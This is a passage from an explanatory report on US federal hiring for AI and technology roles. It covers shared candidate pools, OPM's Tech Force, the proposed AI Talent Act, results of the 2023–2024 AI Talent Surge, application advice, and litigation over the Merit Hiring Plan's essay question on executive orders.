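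FAS attributes the distrust partly to the rule that agencies must verify another agency's criteria, which in practice leads to a second screening that the rule does not require. The form for the GS-14 pool covered the job, not the applicants, and a manager could fill it in quickly. But it also included a warning that skipping it created a "significant risk" of unqualified hires, and a footnote made the agency solely responsible for deciding whether the list was suitable. An HR office that reads this will probably want to check the candidates itself, and in that pool it also had good reason to, because no expert had interviewed them. Involving the agencies' own experts, as the 2020 pilot did, would address both problems.

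Firm commitments would only partly help with shifting demand. An agency can have a funded, named position in December and lose permission to fill it in January, as happened in 2025. Public explanations to the President's Management Council, a group of senior agency officials, would put pressure on agencies that sign up casually, but would not protect candidates from a freeze or a budget cut.

Managers' ignorance of the lists looks easier to fix. The government has more than 200,000 hiring managers, and most hire very few people in their careers. They hear about a pool, if at all, through memos sent to senior HR officials. In August 2024, OMB and OPM told agencies to check existing shared certificates before starting a new hiring action, and FAS reports that they mostly did not. A prompt in the software would cost money to build, but it would reach managers when the information is useful,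 without relying on them to remember a memo.

Agencies share a candidate list but then interview and make offers separately, which FAS regards as the central design error. A candidate who applied once may still face several slow hiring processes. Joint interview days would help most in a hiring surge, or for roles that agencies fill by the dozen every year. They would be hard to justify for a specialist whom only two offices want. FAS also proposes permanently open pools for common jobs, including IT managers and contracting officers, so that agencies could hire as vacancies arise.

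Other obstacles arise before recruitment starts. When OPM and the Permitting Council, a federal body that coordinates approvals for large projects, created a pool of environmental protection specialists, they found that some of the advertised grades had no standard assessment. Developing the missing assessments delayed the list. Rules on where a job is located and whether it is permanent or temporary can also stop an agency from using a certificate for its field offices or short-term work. HR staff were unsure how veterans' preference applied when lists crossed between open competitions and internal promotions, and FAS wants OPM to issue specific guidance with every pool.

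The essay rests on one insider's experience and gives no figures for how many certificates expired unused or how often agencies screened candidates twice, so readers can't tell which problem prevented the most hires. Still, the author is criticizing a program they helped to run, and OPM's instructions support the complaint about permissions. To hire from the GS-14 pool, a manager needed an account, a trained coordinator and two forms, and then OPM had to approve the selection.

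### OPM's case for central pools

OPM has argued for pooling candidates under both the Biden and Trump administrations. When it launched Talent Pools in 2023, its associate director Veronica Hinton said applicants would need to apply only once, agencies would fill jobs faster and each certificate would lead to more hires. Newhouse (2026) noted in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* that OPM's current director, Scott Kupor, was promoting multi-agency postings that the previous administration had also used.

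*Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026), a June 2026 memo to agencies, reports 3,529 qualified candidates available for immediate hire: 1,829 in technology, 928 in project management and analysis, and 772 in HR, contracting and finance. The total includes 549 people from CyberCorps, a scholarship program whose graduates agencies can hire without competition. The remaining 2,980 were in the pools.

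These totals count people available to hire and don't measure how many were hired. A hiring manager in one city may also have far fewer candidates to choose from than the total. The pool of 494 project managers, for example, covered eight locations from Washington to Seattle.

The assessments also varied in quality. Applicants for Tech Force's GS-14 technology jobs took a commercial technical test and had a technical interview. OPM relied on its standard USA Hire tests and a résumé review for IT specialists at GS-9 and GS-11. A manager hiring from the IT specialist pool therefore has more reason to add a technical interview than one hiring from Tech Force.

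Kupor asked agencies to check the pools before opening duplicate announcements, nearly the same request the August 2024 memo had made. He also told them to name a senior official responsible for each group of occupations, set internal targets for interviews and selections, and track how many offers candidates accept. These steps address some of FAS's complaints about accountability. But agencies set their own targets, and his memo includes no penalty for missing them. It also does not arrange joint interviews, and it asks managers to look for the pools instead of having the software show them.

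Agencies have staff whose job is to promote the lists. OPM's *Updated Guidance on Establishing Agency Talent Teams* (2026) makes shared certificate coordinators responsible for teaching managers and HR specialists to use them. FAS agrees that talent teams are necessary but reports that they have usually lacked money, authority and access to the managers they are supposed to influence.

### The AI Talent Act

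The *AI Talent Act* (2025), a bill in Congress, would give these teams a basis in law. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced it in December 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. It would allow agencies to set up technology and AI talent teams to improve assessments, help write job announcements and share certificates. Each team could include recruiters, subject matter experts and people in non-technical jobs that support AI governance. OPM could create a central team to lead pooled hiring and develop technical assessments.

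Much of what the bill would allow is already possible. Agencies have been able to share certificates since 2016, though Rep. Sara Jacobs's office (2025) lists sharing candidate pools among the things the bill would enable. OPM already runs candidate pools, and the Chance to Compete Act covers assessment by experts. The bill would also stop agencies from relying mainly on automated self-assessments, but it allows waivers, and the restriction would begin five years after enactment, well after the similar requirement in the Chance to Compete Act takes effect.

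The most useful new provision is probably an online platform where agencies could share technical assessments, adapt them and rate how useful they were. The bill would require OPM to build the platform, whereas the talent teams would be optional. An agency that needed a test for machine learning engineers could start from one another agency had used. But OPM would not have to validate the tests, so a poor test could spread quickly if it was popular. The bill provides no money for the platform or the teams, even though FAS identifies lack of funding as one of the main reasons talent teams fail.

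Neither chamber appears to have acted on the bill since its introduction. WTFVote's *AI Talent Act* showed the House version still with the Oversight Committee in June 2026. The Senate companion went to the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee the day it was introduced, and FastDemocracy's *S 3410* listed no further action as of February 2026. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

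## AI hiring since 2023: results, and what applicants should expect

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. Section 10.2 called for a surge in government hiring of AI specialists and gave OPM much of the work. OPM had 60 days to review whether agencies needed direct hire authority for AI jobs, 120 days to issue guidance on pay, and 180 days to issue guidance on skills-based hiring. It also had 90 days to coordinate "a pooled-hiring action informed by subject-matter experts and using skills-based assessments".

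Under that clause, OPM was to combine expert assessment with pooled hiring. It responded with the GS-14 data scientist pool, which only partly met the request, since no expert interviewed the applicants. The 90-day deadline passed in late January 2024, before the certificates were due.

OPM granted the direct hire authority sooner, in December 2023, for AI jobs held by IT specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers, management and program analysts, data scientists and operations researchers. OPM also let agencies make appointments of up to four years, outside the competitive service, to carry out the order.

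### What the AI Talent Surge produced

The main count comes from *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), a report to the president that covers the first five months. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force, which the order set up to run the surge, wrote the report.

| Route | Rise in AI applicants | Hires, Oct. 30, 2023 to Mar. 31, 2024 | Planned hires, April to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
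| Agencies' own hiring | About 200% | 150+ | Not given |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 604% | 21 | 13 |
| U.S. Digital Service | 2,325% | 1 | 7 |
| U.S. Digital Corps | 176% | 0 | 52 |

The Presidential Innovation Fellows were senior technologists who advised an agency for a year, and the U.S. Digital Corps takes people early in their careers for two years. Applicants far outnumbered hires in these months. The Digital Service had 507 applicants with AI or related skills and had hired one of them by the end of March, though it also hired technologists for other work.

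Agencies reported their own figures, which included "AI-enabling" staff as well as AI specialists. The task force used that term to include lawyers, program managers and technical recruiters. The agency total excludes the Defense Department, which planned to hire more than 2,500 such people by the end of fiscal year 2024, several times the number planned by all the other agencies combined.

OPM (2024) reported in November that the surge had brought more than 250 "AI practitioners" on board in its first year. That is close to the 244 expected from the April figures, which included 172 hires already made and 72 more that the fellowship programs planned to make by August. But subtracting the April total from OPM's would not show how many people joined in between, because OPM did not define "practitioner" and counted people who had started work, while the April report counted hires.

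Neither total shows how many people were hired through SME-QA or a shared certificate. The April table sorts hires by the organization that recruited them, and an agency could have assessed its 150 hires by questionnaire, expert interview or some other method. About 30 percent of AI job announcements used direct hire authority, but the share of hires could differ, because one announcement may lead to no hires or to dozens. The Department of Homeland Security was using the authority to recruit 50 people for its AI Corps. Direct hire can also be combined with both reforms, as the GS-14 pool showed. If OPM kept to its April schedule for that pool, none of the hires in the April report came from it, though some of the 250 may have.

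Job fairs may have helped hiring as much as any formal list. At a "Tech to Gov" fair in fall 2023, 32 agencies advertised about 100 technology jobs to 4,500 prospective applicants, and the task force credits the event with more than 100 hires. Some agencies at these fairs checked qualifications and made tentative offers on the spot, avoiding the delay between interview and offer that undermines many shared lists. The task force does not say how many of the hires were for AI work, or how many would have applied anyway.

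### What ended in January 2025 and what continued

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and froze civilian hiring. The revocation removed the legal basis for the order's task force and hiring targets, and no final count of hires from the surge appears to exist. The freeze still applied that September, when OPM's *Merit Hiring Plan Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gave October 15 as the end date. The freeze covered most of the year from September 2024 to September 2025, when agencies had planned to hire more than 500 additional AI staff.

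Many of the tools outlasted the order. OPM's AI direct hire authority is still in effect, and its *Merit Hiring Plan Resources* still include the April 2024 AI competency model, which lists the skills that AI jobs require. In July 2026, the U.S. Digital Corps graduated its largest class yet (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). In August 2026, OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the center of their staffing plans and set a government-wide goal that at least 33 percent of outside hires be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

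### Tech Force from list to desk

OPM launched Tech Force in December 2025 and aimed for a first cohort of 1,000. It runs the announcement and the assessment, and agencies choose from the resulting lists. Kupor's memo of June 2, 2026 shows three lists, all for GS-14 jobs in series 2210 (information technology) in the Washington area:

- 431 software engineers
- 271 project managers
- 209 data analysts

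That made 911 people eligible for hire. All had taken a technical test from an outside company, passed a résumé review and had a technical interview. The engineers and data analysts also had a screening interview. This assessment is more demanding than the one for the 2024 data scientist pool, and it should give managers less reason to test people again. The memo still tells agencies to hold their own structured interviews before selecting anyone.

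Far fewer people had started work. Except for the June 2 count, the figures below come from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Number | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| May | About 200 | Hired |
| May | 10 | At work |
| June 2 | 911 | On the lists and available |
| June | About 60 | At work |
| November 17 | About 500 | At work |

Some of the 500 came from outside the 911, because OPM hires on a rolling basis and has opened new tracks, including NASA Force in March and the Pentagon's War Force in June. The two numbers therefore can't be used to calculate a success rate for the lists. By a rough estimate, 80 to 90 people a month started work between June and mid-November. If that pace continues, Tech Force will reach 1,000 around May 2027, about a year and a half after its launch.

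Officials have offered two explanations for the slow start. One came from Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, who said in June that onboarding takes a long time even when Tech Force supplies the candidates. In May, about 190 people had been through selection and were still waiting to start, which supports her explanation. The rapid rise since then also looks like a backlog clearing.

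Pete Waterman, who directs FedRAMP, which reviews the security of cloud services for agencies, blamed veterans' preference in a LinkedIn post in August and was temporarily put on administrative leave over it. Tech Force jobs are in the excepted service, but veterans' preference applies there too. If preference were the main obstacle, managers would be failing to select people from the lists. Outsiders can't check whether they are, because OPM has not published the number of interviews, selections and refusals for each list. The delay visible in May came after selection, when preference no longer matters.

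OPM did not address either explanation directly. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the program was bringing people in as quickly as possible and that "we are going to hit our goal." Kupor said in November that the program was going "really well" and that more tracks for particular departments would follow.

### Which jobs the pools cover

Tech Force is the first program to consider for software engineers, data analysts and technical project managers who can work in Washington. FedScoop describes it as a program for early-career workers, but the three June lists all required applicants to qualify at GS-14, a senior grade. People with less experience may do better with the IT specialist pool at GS-9 and GS-11, which covered ten locations in June, or with the Digital Corps.

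In 2024, the task force described the Digital Corps as a two-year fellowship that ended in a permanent federal job. By contrast, a current Tech Force posting offers a term of up to two years, which the agency may extend to four, with no promotion potential. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that a House bill introduced in November 2026 would give these employees a faster path to permanent posts. Until such a bill becomes law, applicants should assume that a Tech Force job will end.

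The pools offer little to someone who wants to work on AI policy. The closest matches in the June memo were 494 project managers at GS-13 and 434 project analysts at GS-9, both in series 0343, management and program analysis. OPM assessed the managers on project management and writing, and nothing in the memo suggests that either group was tested on knowledge of AI or regulation.

Agencies fill most AI policy jobs through their own announcements, in whatever job series fits the work. For example, a rule on automated lending decisions may need a lawyer and an economist, while an agency's internal AI policy may need a program analyst. The job title may not include "AI", so applicants may find more openings by also searching USAJOBS by series and agency. The AI direct hire authority covers program analysts, so an agency can hire an AI policy analyst quickly if the job qualifies. University,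 nonprofit and state or local government staff can also join an agency temporarily under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a route the task force called underused.

Agencies can use expert assessment for non-technical jobs too. The State Department has used SME-QA to hire foreign affairs officers, civil servants who work on foreign policy. The experts already do that work, and they base their questions on an analysis of the job. For an AI post of this kind, skill in training models would count only if the job required it, so a candidate should prepare to explain how they would brief a negotiator or assess another country's proposal.

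### Preparing an application

Applicants have to do much of their preparation before a job is announced. Some expert-assessed postings have reached their application limit and closed within two days of opening, so someone who starts writing a résumé when the job opens may miss it. Other postings stay open longer. OPM's *Mission Engineer*, a Tech Force announcement for the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), is open until 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on December 22, 2026. The closing date and any cap on applications are the first things to check.

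Applicants also have to meet the basic requirement for the job's series, however much experience they have. The Mission Engineer job is in general engineering or physical science, and the engineering option normally requires an engineering degree. People without a technical degree have a better chance in series 2210, which Tech Force used for its June lists and which OPM has been moving to skills-based hiring.

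Applicants must also show "specialized experience", meaning past work that matches the duties of the job at roughly the right level. All the evidence has to fit into a résumé of two pages, the limit on USAJOBS since September 27, 2025. Someone applying for the Mission Engineer job would do well to give most of that space to simulations they have built, and to state:

- what the simulation modeled and who used the results
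- which parts they wrote themselves, and in what language
- when they did the work and for how long

A list of programming languages is weak evidence of skill. In an expert assessment, the reviewer has to name a missing competency to reject an applicant, so applicants should make each competency in the announcement easy to find in their résumés. Copying the announcement's phrases may get a résumé past a personnel specialist but is unlikely to impress a practitioner.

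Practitioners also tend to ask follow-up questions in interviews, so candidates should expect to defend the choices they made on a project and to explain what went wrong. Candidates from a pool may then face another interview at each interested agency.

When an announcement includes the option to share an application with other agencies, agreeing usually has no downside and may lead to more interviews. Applicants who agree have to keep checking their email, since an agency using a shared certificate may allow only three days to reply. Tech Force agencies share the announcement itself, and their conditions vary. According to the Mission Engineer posting, candidates should confirm the conditions with whichever agency contacts them. The posted conditions include a top-secret clearance with access to restricted intelligence, no remote work and a salary of $143,913 to $187,093.

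Being on a shared list or being selected by a manager does not guarantee an offer. Under OPM's *Guidance on Agency Leadership Involvement in Implementing the Merit Hiring Plan*, an agency committee reviews the candidate's résumé, essay answers and interview notes, and must approve the selection before the agency makes even a tentative offer. Background checks follow. Candidates should keep their current jobs and continue applying elsewhere until they have a final offer and a start date.

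### The essay questions

The Merit Hiring Plan put its four essay questions in announcements for most competitive service jobs at GS-5 and above. The most disputed question began, "How would you help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities," and asked applicants to name one or two that were significant to them and explain how they would help carry them out.

Critics called the question a loyalty test. *Trump's 'Merit Hiring Plan' Has a First Amendment Problem* (Ascher and Harris, 2025) argued that it was unlawful, and three government employee unions sued OPM in November 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*, the unions argued that the question compels applicants to express political beliefs, discourages dissenters from applying and lets political appointees favor people who share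 their views. They also argued that collecting such information violates the Privacy Act.

OPM defends the essays by pointing to its June 2025 guidance, which told agencies not to score them, to treat them like a cover letter and not to use them as an "ideological litmus test". Applicants could skip them without penalty. After the unions sued, Kupor repeated that the essays were strictly optional and that hiring decisions could not consider political beliefs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Unions Sue Over 'Loyalty Question' in Trump Hiring*. In court, the government argued that there was no evidence that the question hurt anyone's chances.

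These safeguards are real, but applicants can't easily rely on them. The hiring manager reads the answers, and agency leaders read them when deciding whether to approve a selection. An answer can still influence a decision even if it isn't scored, and an applicant who leaves the question blank can't know how those readers will interpret that. The lack of evidence of harm is also only weakly reassuring, because an agency that rejected someone over an essay would be unlikely to record the reason.

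Until April 2026, agencies could exempt positions for which they thought the questions were unsuitable. OPM then made the questions mandatory in announcements for GS-5 to GS-15 and senior professional jobs. They remained optional for promotions among existing federal employees, and the requirement continued to exclude teachers, seasonal workers and blue-collar jobs. Agencies still had to let applicants submit applications without answering the questions.

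On September 11, 2026, Judge George O'Toole in Boston blocked this rule's question on executive orders while the case continues, finding that the unions were likely to succeed on their First Amendment claim, according to AFSCME (2026), one of the unions. By then more than 70,000 job postings had included the question. In late November OPM's page of hiring resources still listed the April update as its latest guidance on the essays, so an HR office that relied on that page could miss the ruling.

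Each answer may still be up to 200 words, and applicants must still certify that they wrote it themselves, without a consultant or an AI system such as ChatGPT. The 2025 requirement covered only the competitive service, so a Tech Force announcement may not include the essays. People who answered the blocked question before the ruling have less protection. Wagner (2026), in *Judge halts 'favorite EO' question on federal job applications*, reported that the judge found he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had.
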